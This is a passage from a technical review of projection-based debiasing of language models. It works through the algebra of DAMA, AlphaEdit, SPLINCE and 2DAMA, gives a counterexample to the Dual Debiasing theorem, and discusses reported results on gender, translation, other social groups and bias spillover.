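Let the columns of $U$ be the keys from stereotyped prompts, and let $P_U$ be the orthogonal projection onto the subspace they span. Every key splits into a part inside that subspace, $P_Uu$, and a part perpendicular to it. An editor who wants to delete only what the first part contributes to $C$ can subtract $P_CW(P_Uu)$ from the output. This gives the matrix

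$$W' = W - P_CWP_U.$$

As intended, $W'$ gives the same output as the full projection when $u$ is a bias key or a linear combination of bias keys, because then $P_Uu = u$ and $W'u = Wu - P_CWu$. If $u$ is perpendicular to all the bias keys, then $P_Uu = 0$ and $W'u = Wu$, so the output does not change.

This is also the smallest change to the weights, measured by the sum of squared entries, that stops the layer from writing to $C$ for the given keys. If the keys span the whole key space, $P_U$ is the identity and the edit is the same as DAMA's.

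For a key that is neither inside the subspace nor perpendicular to it, the error is the length of $P_CWP_Uu$. This is usually smaller than the error of the full projection, but not always. Suppose $W$ maps the part of a key inside the subspace to 3 units along a bias direction, and the perpendicular part to −3. These cancel, so the full projection changes nothing, while the restricted edit removes the 3 and leaves the −3.

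The restricted edit has two practical weaknesses. First, all of DAMA's English prompts end in "because" or "that", so their keys also contain whatever the layer computes for those words in any sentence, and ordinary text will rarely produce keys perpendicular to them. Subtracting the average key before computing $P_U$ would reduce this overlap. Second, a profession outside the training prompts has a key partly outside the subspace, so some of its stereotype would survive. Limisiewicz and colleagues gave a similar reason for MEMIT's poor results on new professions.

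A related edit limits only the input. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, remove toxic directions from the final residual stream, just before the matrix $W_0$ that turns it into scores for the next token. If $P_S$ projects onto the toxic subspace, the new scores for a stream $h$ are

$$W_0(I - \beta P_S)h, \qquad 0 < \beta \le 1.$$

The paper proves that the scores stay exactly the same for every $h$ perpendicular to that subspace, by the same reasoning as above. Singh and colleagues find the directions from gradients, which measure how the log-probability of a toxic token responds to small changes in $h$. The edit reduced toxicity by 38% in Mistral 7B. They present the edit as an alternative to changing weights, but the formula shows that an editor could store it in $W_0$, provided the model does not also use that matrix as its embedding table. This edit deletes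 everything that the toxic part of the input contributes, while the restricted edit deletes only the part of that contribution in a chosen output subspace.

### Protecting chosen inputs

An editor can also list the inputs to protect instead of the inputs to change. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, a method for rewriting facts that they presented at ICLR 2025, do this with a null-space constraint. Let the columns of $K_0$ be keys whose outputs should stay the same, and let $N$ be the orthogonal projection onto the directions perpendicular to all of them. Then $NK_0 = 0$, so for any change $\Delta$,

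$$(W + \Delta N)K_0 = WK_0.$$

The method then optimizes $\Delta$ to produce the new facts. It needs no separate penalty for disturbing the protected facts, because no choice of $\Delta$ can affect them.

To estimate $K_0$, Fang and colleagues use keys from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia. Each key has far fewer than 100,000 entries, so there may be no direction exactly perpendicular to all the keys. The method therefore computes the eigenvalues of $K_0K_0^\top$, which measure how far the keys extend along each direction. It keeps the directions with eigenvalues of at most 0.01, so the protection is approximate.

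After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the model edited with AlphaEdit gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. The constraint helped preserve closely related facts, but many still changed. The score for leaving these facts unchanged fell from 89.5 before editing to 67.9 with AlphaEdit and 51.6 with MEMIT.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained almost the same scores for these tests. They also found that performance was maintained through 3,000 edits but declined after about 5,000, and that the advantage was uneven on newer model families. Heavy editing also reduced general ability and weakened refusals of unsafe requests. For debiasing, which an editor might do only once, the limit on repeated edits matters less than the guarantee's restriction to a fixed sample of keys. Suresh and Hariharan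 point out that the guarantee does not extend to the intended knowledge if the method finds the wrong keys.

The same constraint can work for a bias edit. To delete the output in $C$ for the bias keys while protecting $K_0$, an editor can use

$$W' = W - P_CWU(NU)^+,$$

where $^+$ denotes the pseudoinverse, which acts as an inverse here if the columns of $NU$ are independent. In the toy layer, let the bias key be $(1, 2)$ for "lifeguard" and the protected key $(2, 1)$ for "king". The three edits then give these outputs:

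| Key | Original | Full projection | Input-restricted | Null-space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), "lifeguard" | (2, 2, 3) | (0, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 3) |
| (2, 1), "king" | (4, 1, 3) | (1.5, −1.5, 3) | (2.4, −0.6, 3) | (4, 1, 3) |
| (2, −1) | (4, −1, 1) | (2.5, −2.5, 1) | (4, −1, 1) | (6.7, 1.7, 1) |
| (1, −2) | (2, −2, −1) | (2, −2, −1) | (3.2, −0.8, −1) | (5.3, 1.3, −1) |

Only the null-space edit removes the stereotype and fully keeps the fact, but it changes the last two outputs much more than the other edits do. The "lifeguard" key overlaps heavily with the "king" key, so the edit can only use the small part that differs, which it multiplies by a large factor. The output for any other key with a component in that direction also changes a lot. In a real model, the keys for "The lifeguard laughed because" and "The king laughed because" probably also overlap heavily, since the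 prompts differ by one word.

### Preserving a signal instead of an output

Exact preservation of outputs is a strict demand. An editor might accept changes to individual outputs as long as the layer's link with factual gender stays the same. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, express this as a second constraint on LEACE, the smallest edit that removes a vector's covariance with a concept. For a vector $x$, a stereotypical signal $z_b$ and a factual signal $z_f$, their projection $R$ must satisfy

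$$R\operatorname{Cov}(x, z_b) = 0, \qquad R\operatorname{Cov}(x, z_f) = \operatorname{Cov}(x, z_f).$$

The method chooses the matrix with the smallest expected squared change among all those that satisfy both conditions. It was first called SPLICE, but later work such as *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) calls it SPLINCE.

The solution resembles LEACE, with its steps of whitening, deleting and undoing the whitening. Let $M$ be the whitening matrix, and let the columns of $G$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 that span everything LEACE keeps after whitening. Let the columns of $H$ span the whitened factual covariance, together with the directions perpendicular to both signals. Then

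$$R = M^+H(G^\top H)^{-1}G^\top M.$$

Replacing $H$ with $G$ gives LEACE. Both projections delete the same subspace, but SPLINCE has a different range, which leaves the factual covariance unchanged.

The earlier two-dimensional example shows the difference. Its coordinates have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the stereotypical covariance points along $(1, 0)$. Let the factual covariance be $(1, 1)$:

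| Edit | Edited vector | Factual covariance after the edit | Expected squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal removal | $(0,\ x_2)$ | (0, 1) | 1.00 |
| LEACE | $(0.8x_2,\ x_2)$ | (0.8, 1) | 0.36 |
| SPLINCE | $(x_2,\ x_2)$ | (1, 1) | 0.40 |

Here, preserving the factual signal requires little extra change to the vectors. The change grows quickly as the two signals become more closely aligned. If the factual covariance were $(1, 0.1)$, SPLINCE would have to output $(10x_2, x_2)$, with an expected squared change of 85. If the covariances were parallel, no matrix could satisfy both constraints. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that prioritizing preservation can distort vectors, and that the method sometimes fails in a model's middle layers.

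They tested it on the last layer of three Llama models, using the profession prompts from DAMA. They ran the regression on the logarithm of the ratio of the pronoun probabilities instead of their difference. Unlike the difference, this logarithm does not shrink merely because both pronouns become rarer. The table shows the factor by which the ratio of "he" to "she" rises when a word's stereotypical or factual score increases by one. A factor of 1 means no effect. SAL, which also guarantees linear guardedness, deletes the covariance with an orthogonal projection.

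| Model | Signal | Original | SAL | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotypical | 3.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| | Factual | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotypical | 3.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| | Factual | 20.20 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotypical | 3.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| | Factual | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

All three edits removed the stereotypical effect and slightly reversed it. SPLINCE kept the strongest factual effect in every model, but it raised the factor by more than half in both Llama 2 models and lowered it by 29% in Llama 3. Preserving a covariance therefore does not guarantee the same predictions, which also depend on how the final matrix combines the edited coordinates.

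On WinoBias, SPLINCE also improved accuracy more than the other two edits in two of the three models, mainly on anti-stereotypical sentences. These tests changed the vectors while the model ran, and Holstege and colleagues leave weight edits outside the paper's scope. A weight edit would be algebraically possible, since $R$ could multiply an output matrix like any other projection, with a constant added to keep the average.

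### The Dual Debiasing theorem

2DAMA has the same goal but projects weights. It adds a step called Dual Debiasing to DAMA-LEACE. Limisiewicz and colleagues support that step with a theorem about when LEACE already preserves the factual signal. Its assumptions are as follows:

- The signals $z_b$ and $z_f$ are conditionally independent given $x$. Once $x$ is known, learning one says nothing more about the other.
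- The vector $x$ covaries with the two signals through perpendicular subspaces.

Under these assumptions, the theorem states that the LEACE edit $R$ for $z_b$ satisfies

$$\operatorname{Cov}(Rx, z_f) = \operatorname{Cov}(x, z_f).$$

The proof writes LEACE as $R = I - M^+QM$, where $Q$ projects onto the whitened stereotypical covariance. The factual covariance $s_f$ then becomes

$$Rs_f = s_f - M^+QMs_f,$$

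which equals $s_f$ if $Q$ deletes nothing from $Ms_f$. For this, the two covariances must be perpendicular *after* whitening. The published proof gets there by treating the whitening matrix as orthogonal, that is, as a rotation or reflection, which would preserve right angles. But whitening also stretches some directions more than others, so it can turn perpendicular covariances into slanted ones.

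A counterexample uses the same two coordinates as before, with

$$z_b = x_1 - 0.8x_2, \qquad z_f = x_2 - 0.8x_1.$$

The two signals' covariances with $x$ are $(0.36, 0)$ and $(0, 0.36)$, which are perpendicular. The signals are also conditionally independent given $x$, because $x$ determines both. Both assumptions therefore hold, but the conclusion is false, because LEACE outputs $(0.8x_2, x_2)$, whose covariance with $z_f$ is $(0.288, 0.36)$ instead of $(0, 0.36)$.

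The theorem can be repaired by assuming that $s_b^\top\Sigma^{-1}s_f = 0$, where $s_b$ and $s_f$ are the covariances of $x$ with the stereotypical signal and the other signal, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of $x$. This condition means that the best linear predictions of the two signals from $x$ are uncorrelated. The theorem then doesn't need conditional independence, which the published proof never uses. Holstege and colleagues note a corresponding condition for their own method, which reduces to LEACE only when the two subspaces are perpendicular after whitening.

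Limisiewicz and colleagues call conditional independence "strong and unlikely to hold" for the signals in a real model. They suspect that the two kinds of gender become correlated in the training text, where the distinction between them is often vague and depends on context. The repaired condition is no more likely to hold exactly. 2DAMA therefore replaces the theorem with a practical rule, and Limisiewicz and colleagues say in the preprint that they abandon the theorem's guarantees.

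### Choosing which dimensions to exempt

2DAMA needs examples of both signals. The stereotypical ones are the 2,409 prompts about professions. For the factual ones, Limisiewicz and colleagues put 13 pairs of words, such as "king" and "queen", into the same 11 templates, which gives 286 prompts. In each layer, the method then works as follows:

1. It whitens the layer's outputs and computes their covariance with the factual and the stereotypical signal.
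2. It places the two covariance matrices side by side and uses a singular value decomposition to find a set of perpendicular directions.
3. For each direction, it compares how much of the covariance is stereotypical and how much is factual.
4. It exempts the directions that are overwhelmingly factual and deletes the rest, as in DAMA-LEACE.

A threshold $t$ sets the boundary in step 4, but the paper describes the rule in two incompatible ways. According to the main text, the method *deletes* dimensions with a factual correlation $t$ times higher than the stereotypical one. According to a figure caption, it *preserves* a dimension if its stereotypical covariance is below the threshold.

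The results fit the caption. The preserved dimensions contain 31–46% of the factual covariance in each layer but only about 1% of the stereotypical covariance, whereas the rule in the main text would have preserved the most stereotypical ones. The appendix also reports that a higher $t$ protects factual gender more and removes stereotypes less. The rule is therefore to preserve a dimension if

$$\text{stereotypical variance} < t \times \text{factual variance}.$$

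With the paper's usual setting of $t = 0.05$, the edit keeps a dimension only if its factual variance is more than 20 times its stereotypical variance. For instance, the edit keeps a dimension with a factual variance of 0.60 if its stereotypical variance is 0.02, but deletes the dimension, including its factual variance, if its stereotypical variance is 0.05. At $t = 1$, the edit would keep both dimensions.

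Across the 12 edited layers of Llama 2 13B, 2DAMA deleted 7,043 dimensions and preserved 210, or 12–22 per layer. It removed about 99% of the stereotypical covariance in every layer, but also 54–69% of the factual covariance (61% on average). Most of the factual signal was therefore in dimensions that carried too much of the stereotype for 2DAMA to preserve them.

Limisiewicz and colleagues observe that factual gender is concentrated in a few dimensions with high covariance, while the stereotype is spread thinly over many. Part of this contrast may come from the data, since a covariance matrix estimated from 286 prompts has rank at most 286, and the prompts contain only 26 different gendered words, compared with 219 professions.

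### Results in English

The next table compares the three edits on Llama 2 (2023) and Llama 3 (2024). Limisiewicz and colleagues edited 12 layers of the 13B model and nine layers of each smaller model. The table reverses the paper's two ARC labels, which are almost certainly swapped because they assign the higher scores to the harder Challenge set.

| Model and edit | $a_s$ | $a_f$ | $b$ | $\Delta S$ | $\Delta G$ | Perplexity | ARC Easy (%) | ARC Challenge (%) |
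|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 2 7B** | 0.234 | 0.311 | 0.090 | 33.6 | 7.3 | 21.28 | 70.2 | 42.5 |
| DAMA | 0.144 | 0.205 | 0.032 | 27.3 | 6.8 | 21.51 | 69.8 | 42.8 |
| DAMA-LEACE | 0.118 | 0.171 | 0.028 | 22.9 | 5.4 | 23.81 | 68.3 | 41.2 |
| 2DAMA | 0.128 | 0.187 | 0.042 | 22.9 | 5.7 | 23.66 | 67.5 | 42.0 |
| **Llama 2 13B** | 0.244 | 0.322 | 0.097 | 35.0 | 0.3 | 19.68 | 72.6 | 46.8 |
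| DAMA | 0.099 | 0.160 | 0.030 | 26.4 | 2.4 | 18.94 | 71.6 | 45.0 |
| DAMA-LEACE | 0.098 | 0.159 | 0.026 | 26.5 | 2.4 | 19.67 | 71.3 | 46.4 |
| 2DAMA | 0.119 | 0.206 | 0.023 | 27.0 | 1.9 | 19.90 | 71.2 | 46.1 |
| **Llama 3 8B** | 0.262 | 0.333 | 0.082 | 36.8 | 2.7 | – | 67.1 | 39.9 |
| DAMA | 0.069 | 0.090 | 0.144 | 20.3 | 4.2 | – | 64.6 | 38.1 |
| DAMA-LEACE | 0.084 | 0.157 | 0.082 | 18.8 | 2.7 | – | 63.0 | 39.8 |
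| 2DAMA | 0.140 | 0.209 | 0.051 | 18.7 | 2.4 | – | 63.5 | 37.9 |

DAMA-LEACE matched or beat DAMA on most bias measures. In Llama 2 7B it reduced bias further than DAMA but raised perplexity by 12%, compared with 1% for DAMA. In the 13B model the two edits had almost the same effects.

2DAMA kept more of the factual coefficient $a_f$ than DAMA-LEACE in all three models, but it also left more of the stereotypical coefficient $a_s$. A weaker edit of any kind would do the same, so the better test is whether 2DAMA loses less factual gender *for each unit of stereotype it removes*. The following shares come from the coefficients above:

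| Model | DAMA: removed from $a_s$ / $a_f$ | DAMA-LEACE: removed from $a_s$ / $a_f$ | 2DAMA: removed from $a_s$ / $a_f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 38% / 34% | 50% / 45% | 45% / 40% |
| Llama 2 13B | 59% / 50% | 60% / 51% | 51% / 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74% / 73% | 68% / 53% | 47% / 37% |

By this test, the exemption clearly worked in the 13B model, where it reduced the factual loss from 85% to 70% of the stereotypical loss. In Llama 2 7B it made little difference. In Llama 3, the ratio was about 80% with or without the exemption, so a milder version of DAMA-LEACE might have done as well. Even so, 2DAMA improved on the original DAMA, which removed nearly equal shares of both signals from Llama 3.

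The drop in covariance within the edited layers also overstates the change in behaviour. In the 13B model, 2DAMA removed 99% of the stereotypical covariance but reduced $a_s$ by only 51%. The unedited layers still contribute part of the stereotype, and the 99% figure comes from the prompts that the method used to choose its directions, whereas $a_s$ comes from other professions.

On WinoBias, 2DAMA reduced $\Delta S$ about as much as DAMA-LEACE did. The paper's results table doesn't include overall WinoBias accuracy, so the smaller gap could again come partly from worse answers to the pro-stereotypical sentences.

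Llama 3 lost the most general ability, with a drop of 3.6 percentage points on ARC Easy after 2DAMA. Limisiewicz and colleagues suggest that they may have edited too many of its layers. They omit its perplexity because its vocabulary differs from Llama 2's, although they could still have compared its perplexity before and after the edit. They also tested Llama 2 7B on MMLU, where its accuracy fell from 35.5% to 34.0% after 2DAMA.

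### Translation into German and Czech

Translation is a harder test of the distinction between the two signals, because German and Czech force the model to choose a gender where English does not. Limisiewicz and colleagues edited ALMA-R 13B, a 2024 translation model based on Llama 2. They gave it an English sentence and its translation, cut off just before a gendered word. For "The salesperson is not working today", the next German word is "Der" for a man or "Die" for a woman. Czech has no articles, so the gendered word is instead "that" (*ten* or *ta*) or a past-tense verb (*byl* or *byla*).

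The same word can mark different genders in different German sentences. "Der" is masculine in "Das ist der" ("That is the"), but feminine in "Ich antwortete der" ("I answered the"). A direction that only makes "der" more likely would therefore not be a gender direction.

The main test, WinoMT, uses English sentences that determine a person's gender and checks whether the translated profession has the right form. The score is F1, which combines the share of the model's forms that are right with the share of the required forms that it produces. $\Delta S$ and $\Delta G$ are the same differences as in WinoBias, with F1 in place of accuracy, and zero is ideal for both. A second test, BUG, uses naturally occurring sentences instead of templates. The last column shows chrF, which measures translation quality by the overlap of short character sequences with a human translation.

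| Language and edit | WinoMT $\Delta S$ | WinoMT $\Delta G$ | BUG $\Delta S$ | BUG $\Delta G$ | chrF from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **German**, unedited | 30.5 | 3.7 | 7.8 | 32.5 | 58.1 |
| DAMA-LEACE | 20.5 | 10.0 | 5.4 | 33.6 | 55.4 |
| 2DAMA, $t = 0.05$ | 22.6 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 27.8 | 54.8 |
| 2DAMA, $t = 1$ | 22.1 | −10.1 | 7.7 | 28.4 | 55.4 |
| **Czech**, unedited | 26.3 | 2.1 | 11.7 | 9.2 | 53.8 |
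| DAMA-LEACE | 21.6 | 17.7 | 10.4 | 18.0 | 50.1 |
| 2DAMA, $t = 0.05$ | 18.0 | 14.6 | 4.5 | 11.0 | 49.9 |
| 2DAMA, $t = 1$ | 22.4 | 7.2 | 8.6 | 9.8 | 50.4 |

Every edit reduced $\Delta S$, but most widened the gap between men and women on WinoMT, $\Delta G$. DAMA-LEACE raised $\Delta G$ from 3.7 to 10.0 in German and from 2.1 to 17.7 in Czech. Losing factual gender could produce this pattern. A model that used masculine forms for everyone would treat pro- and anti-stereotypical sentences alike, so its $\Delta S$ would be near zero, but it would give every woman the wrong gender.

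Exempting factual dimensions helped in both languages. With $t = 0.05$, 2DAMA brought the German $\Delta G$ down to 3.3, slightly better than the unedited model. In Czech, raising $t$ to 1 lowered $\Delta G$ from 14.6 to 7.2 but lost about half of the reduction in $\Delta S$, and the gap between men and women was still more than three times the original. The paper counts a lower $\Delta G$ as better, but the German $\Delta G$ of −10.1 at $t = 1$ is as large a gap as DAMA-LEACE's, in favour of women instead of men.

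Translation from English also got worse. With $t = 0.05$, chrF fell by 3.3 points for German and 3.9 for Czech, and COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, fell by 1.6 and 1.2 points. Translation into English lost at most 0.5 chrF points. Limisiewicz and colleagues suggest that test sets with more men than women may favour a biased model, which could explain some of the loss. The difference between the two directions fits this explanation, since English rarely marks gender, but it would also fit if the edit had damaged the model's German and Czech grammar more generally.

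### Editing in one language and testing in another

Limisiewicz and colleagues also used prompts in one language to edit the model and then tested it in others. They had no Russian prompts, so all the Russian results measure transfer. Each cell gives $\Delta S$ and then $\Delta G$ on WinoMT, for 2DAMA with $t = 0.05$:

| Prompts used for the edit | German | Czech | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited) | 30.5 / 3.7 | 26.3 / 2.1 | 10.2 / 25.7 |
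| English | 28.5 / 11.1 | 21.2 / 7.9 | 7.0 / 31.4 |
| German | 14.4 / 3.3 | 15.1 / 21.6 | 4.0 / 31.3 |
| Czech | 24.3 / 6.2 | 17.2 / 14.6 | 3.9 / 32.0 |
| All three | 24.0 / 8.1 | 18.7 / 23.2 | 1.3 / 33.4 |

Stereotyping fell in every combination, which suggests that the model stores stereotypes partly in directions shared by several languages. German prompts even reduced the Czech $\Delta S$ more than Czech prompts did. English prompts had the least effect on German, perhaps because the model completes them with a pronoun instead of an article.

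The factual signal transferred less well. $\Delta G$ got worse in 11 of the 12 combinations, the exception being the edit made with German prompts and tested in German. In Russian, the combined prompts almost eliminated $\Delta S$ but raised $\Delta G$ from 25.7 to 33.4. A drift towards masculine forms could therefore account for some of the apparent transfer.

The German figures are also inconsistent. For 2DAMA at $t = 0.05$, $\Delta S$ is 22.6 in the previous table and 14.4 in this one, for what appears to be the same edit, although $\Delta G$ is 3.3 in both. The corresponding Czech figures are much closer, at 18.0 and 17.2. If 22.6 is correct, German prompts removed about a quarter of the German $\Delta S$ instead of half.

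Stereotypes can also differ between countries, which limits how far an edit based on English annotations should transfer. In the preprint, Limisiewicz and colleagues give the example of doctors, 36% of whom were women in the United States in 2021, compared with over 70% in Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia. A direction that links "doctor" with men in English may therefore not match the stereotype in Lithuanian, Latvian or Estonian.

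## Other social groups, side effects and rival methods

The tests of DAMA and 2DAMA compare men with women, mostly through pronouns and job titles. Stereotypes also concern race, age and wealth, and they can affect whole answers and images as well as single words. OmniDebias, the method by Lin and colleagues, was tested more widely. Like DAMA, it projects weight matrices once. It keeps the average difference between groups and removes the variation in that difference from job to job.

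### Race, age and economic status

Lin and colleagues edited Janus-Pro-7B and BAGEL-7B, two models that handle both text and images. They estimated the bias directions from gender, race and age. They left out socioeconomic status, to test whether the edit would also reduce a bias that had played no part in the estimate. They measured three kinds of output:

- **Text.** The model describes, for example, a male CEO and a female CEO 12 times each. A separate program turns the answers into vectors, and the distance between the two groups' average vectors measures how much the descriptions differ in meaning. Zero means no difference.
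- **Images.** The model draws people in 100 occupations from prompts that mention no group, and a face classifier guesses each person's gender, race and age. The parity score is 1 if all groups are equally common and 0 if only one appears.
- **Captions.** The model chooses a concept, such as "science", for a photograph of a person. The skew compares a group's share of the photographs given that concept with its share of those that really show it. If these shares are 40% and 50%, the skew for that group is $|\ln(0.4/0.5)| = 0.22$. Zero is ideal.

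The table gives the results for Janus. ForcePrompt adds an instruction to be fair in gender, race and age, and ENTIGEN adds a statement that anyone can hold the occupation. Lin and colleagues' version of FairImagen is also a weight projection. At one middle layer, it deletes the subspace that separates the average vectors of the demographic groups.

| Measure | Original | ForcePrompt | ENTIGEN | FairImagen | OmniDebias |
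|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text distance, gender | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Text distance, race | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Text distance, age | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Text distance, economic status | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Text perplexity | 7.74 | 7.42 | 7.51 | 7.88 | 8.91 |
| Image parity, gender | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Image parity, race | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
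| Image parity, age | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Caption skew, gender | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Caption skew, race | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Caption skew, age | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.23 |

The edit changed little in text. A drop from 0.16 to 0.15 could be anywhere from almost zero to almost 0.02 before rounding, and Lin and colleagues give no margins of error. ForcePrompt's single sentence did better on gender, race and economic status. The prompts did not mention economic status either, so their effect also carried over to it.

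The edit raised perplexity by 15%. Unlike the perplexity in the DAMA tests, this one measures how predictable the model's own answers are to GPT-2, so a rise can mean worse writing or just less formulaic writing. In BAGEL, the text distances for gender, race and age each fell by 0.01, and perplexity stayed at 11.5.

The gains in images were larger. With two genders, the parity score is $1 - 2|p - 0.5|$, where $p$ is either gender's share. A rise from 0.25 to 0.37 means that the more common gender fell from about 88% of the images to about 82%, still far from balanced. Even prompts that assigned a group to each image gave a score of only 0.46, so Janus must have failed to follow some of these instructions or the classifier must have mislabelled some faces. In BAGEL, the edit raised parity from 0.23 to 0.31 for gender, from 0.40 to 0.43 for race and from 0.27 to 0.34 for age.

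The comparison with FairImagen is informative because FairImagen deletes the average differences between groups, which OmniDebias keeps. OmniDebias did better on Janus's text and images, but FairImagen did better on two of the three caption measures. These results don't isolate the effect of deleting the averages, because FairImagen also edits a single layer, while OmniDebias has a separate subspace for every layer that text and images share.

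Individual answers show some of the bias that remains after the edit. The original BAGEL described a female CEO by her hair, eyes and "lean figure". The edited model left out her appearance but credited her with empathy and a commitment to diversity, which it did not mention for a male CEO.

Lin and colleagues used two genders, three races and three age groups, and they list non-binary identities among the gaps to address in later work. Their method compares groups in pairs, so adding groups would require many more comparisons, and each comparison could add directions to delete.

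### Spillover from one bias to another

Editing a model to reduce one bias can increase another. Suppose one direction adds 3 units to a model's preference for a religious stereotype, and a second direction, which mainly encodes race, subtracts 2, leaving a net preference of 1. Deleting the race direction raises the preference to 3. If the race direction had added 2 units instead, deleting it would have lowered the preference from 5 to 3.

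Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, measured how often this happens. They applied four methods to ten models with one to seven billion parameters, targeting gender, race, religion and profession separately. After each of these 160 edits, they tested all four categories with StereoSet's longer items, in which the model chooses between whole sentences that could follow a given one.

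Two of the four methods project activations. "Logit steering" projects one direction out of the residual stream at the second-to-last layer, and "activation patching" does the same at each of the last five layers. BiasEdit changes weights without projecting them, using small trained networks to calculate the changes. The fourth method is prompting the model to give unbiased answers.

The *icat* score, which combines coherence and lack of stereotyping, improved significantly for the targeted category in only 20.6% of the experiments. It got significantly worse for the other categories in 31.5% of the evaluations. Edits against racial stereotypes lowered *icat* by an average of 1.7 points for race and 3.2 points for profession. These averages combine all four methods, so they do not show how much of the harm came from projection.

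Results for the stereotype score *ss* are available by method. Each method had 40 runs:

| Method | Runs that lowered *ss* for the targeted category |
|---|---|
| BiasEdit | 72.5% |
| Prompt | 45.0% |
| Projection at the last five layers | 42.5% |
| Projection at one layer | 35.0% |

An edit that changed *ss* at random would lower it about half the time, so by this count the projections did no better than chance. The projections were also crude. Chand and colleagues estimated a single direction from the final layer's vectors for a few phrases such as "He is" and "She is", then removed it at other layers too. They also intervened near the end of the model, where Limisiewicz and colleagues had found that extending DAMA made both bias and perplexity worse. The poor results are therefore weak evidence against a carefully fitted edit in earlier layers.

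StereoSet has only 78 of these items about religion, so one changed answer moves *ss* by 1.3 points. This small sample may partly explain why religion showed both the largest improvements and the largest deteriorations from spillover.

FairImagen's results on BAGEL show the same kind of trade-off for a weight projection. The edit reduced the caption skew for gender from 0.31 to 0.27 and for age from 0.47 to 0.41, but raised it for race from 0.25 to 0.34. OmniDebias improved all three. It estimates one subspace from all the groups together, which may help avoid such trade-offs, but two models are too few to establish this.

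Some unwanted behaviour may not lie along a few directions. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. Projecting activations reduced unwanted preferences about an answer's length, its position in a list and expressions of uncertainty. It did not work well for sycophancy or for a preference for the writing style of particular models. Fein and colleagues suggest that such preferences overlap with signs of real quality, so removing one direction redirects the preference instead of ending it. They place fairness in this harder group but did not test it.

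### Damage that multiple-choice tests miss

Limisiewicz and colleagues used perplexity and multiple-choice questions to check whether DAMA damaged the model. In *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) show why an edited model also needs to be tested on open-ended writing. They describe ProFS, which projects weights, but did not test it because it mainly targets toxic text. The closest method they tested is Spectral Editing of Activations (SEA), which changes activations in a model's top layers while the model runs. Its linear version projects the activations to try to make answers more truthful. The version aimed at bias adds nonlinear functions, so no weight matrix could reproduce it.

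The table gives scores before and after each edit. BBQ is a set of questions that test whether a model relies on stereotypes. In MT-Bench, another AI model grades open-ended answers from 1 to 10. The last column gives the percentage of HarmBench's harmful requests that the model refused.

| Model | SEA version | BBQ (%) | MT-Bench | MMLU (%) | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Linear, truthfulness | 86.7 → 86.1 | 8.18 → 7.90 | 55.6 → 55.7 | 67.5 → 67.0 |
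| | Nonlinear, bias | 86.7 → 89.3 | 8.18 → 5.07 | 55.6 → 56.5 | 67.5 → 51.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | Linear, truthfulness | 46.1 → 46.4 | 6.96 → 6.63 | 23.7 → 23.5 | 98.5 → 98.5 |
| | Nonlinear, bias | 46.1 → 48.4 | 6.96 → 1.53 | 23.7 → 22.6 | 98.5 → 84.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Linear, truthfulness | 83.7 → 83.3 | 7.50 → 7.45 | 45.4 → 44.2 | 90.5 → 90.5 |
| | Nonlinear, bias | 83.7 → 72.6 | 7.50 → 1.01 | 45.4 → 46.5 | 90.5 → 7.0 |
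| Llama 3.1 70B | Linear, truthfulness | 94.8 → 95.1 | 8.95 → 1.00 | 63.8 → 61.7 | 88.0 → 0.0 |
| | Nonlinear, bias | 94.8 → 90.8 | 8.95 → 1.81 | 63.8 → 72.2 | 88.0 → 9.0 |

The linear projection did little harm to the three smaller models. After the same edit, the 70B model's open-ended answers got the lowest possible grade, although its MMLU score fell by only two points and its BBQ score improved slightly. The nonlinear edit ruined the 70B model's writing but raised its MMLU score by eight points. Anyone who ran only multiple-choice tests would have missed both failures.

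The refusal figures exaggerate the loss of safety in these cases, because Si and colleagues count refusals by searching for set phrases, which a model that writes nonsense will not produce. They also conclude that SEA needs separate tuning for each model, so other settings might have avoided the collapse.

### Hiring and admissions decisions

Lists of pronouns poorly predict how a model treats a job application. Two studies from 2025 tested interventions on hiring decisions, and both edited activations instead of weights.

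Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models whether to interview candidates whose résumés differed only in names that suggested race or gender. In simple tests with instructions against discrimination, the models showed almost no gap between groups. Gaps appeared when the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For example, with a description of Meta and the same instructions against discrimination, Mistral Small 24B's gap between Black and White candidates grew from 2 to 11 percentage points.

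These gaps favoured Black and female candidates. A projection suits this case because, unlike steering, it does not require knowing which group the model favours.

For each layer, Karvonen and Marks estimated one direction $u$ for race and one for gender from short, computer-generated scenarios. They then changed each activation $h$ to

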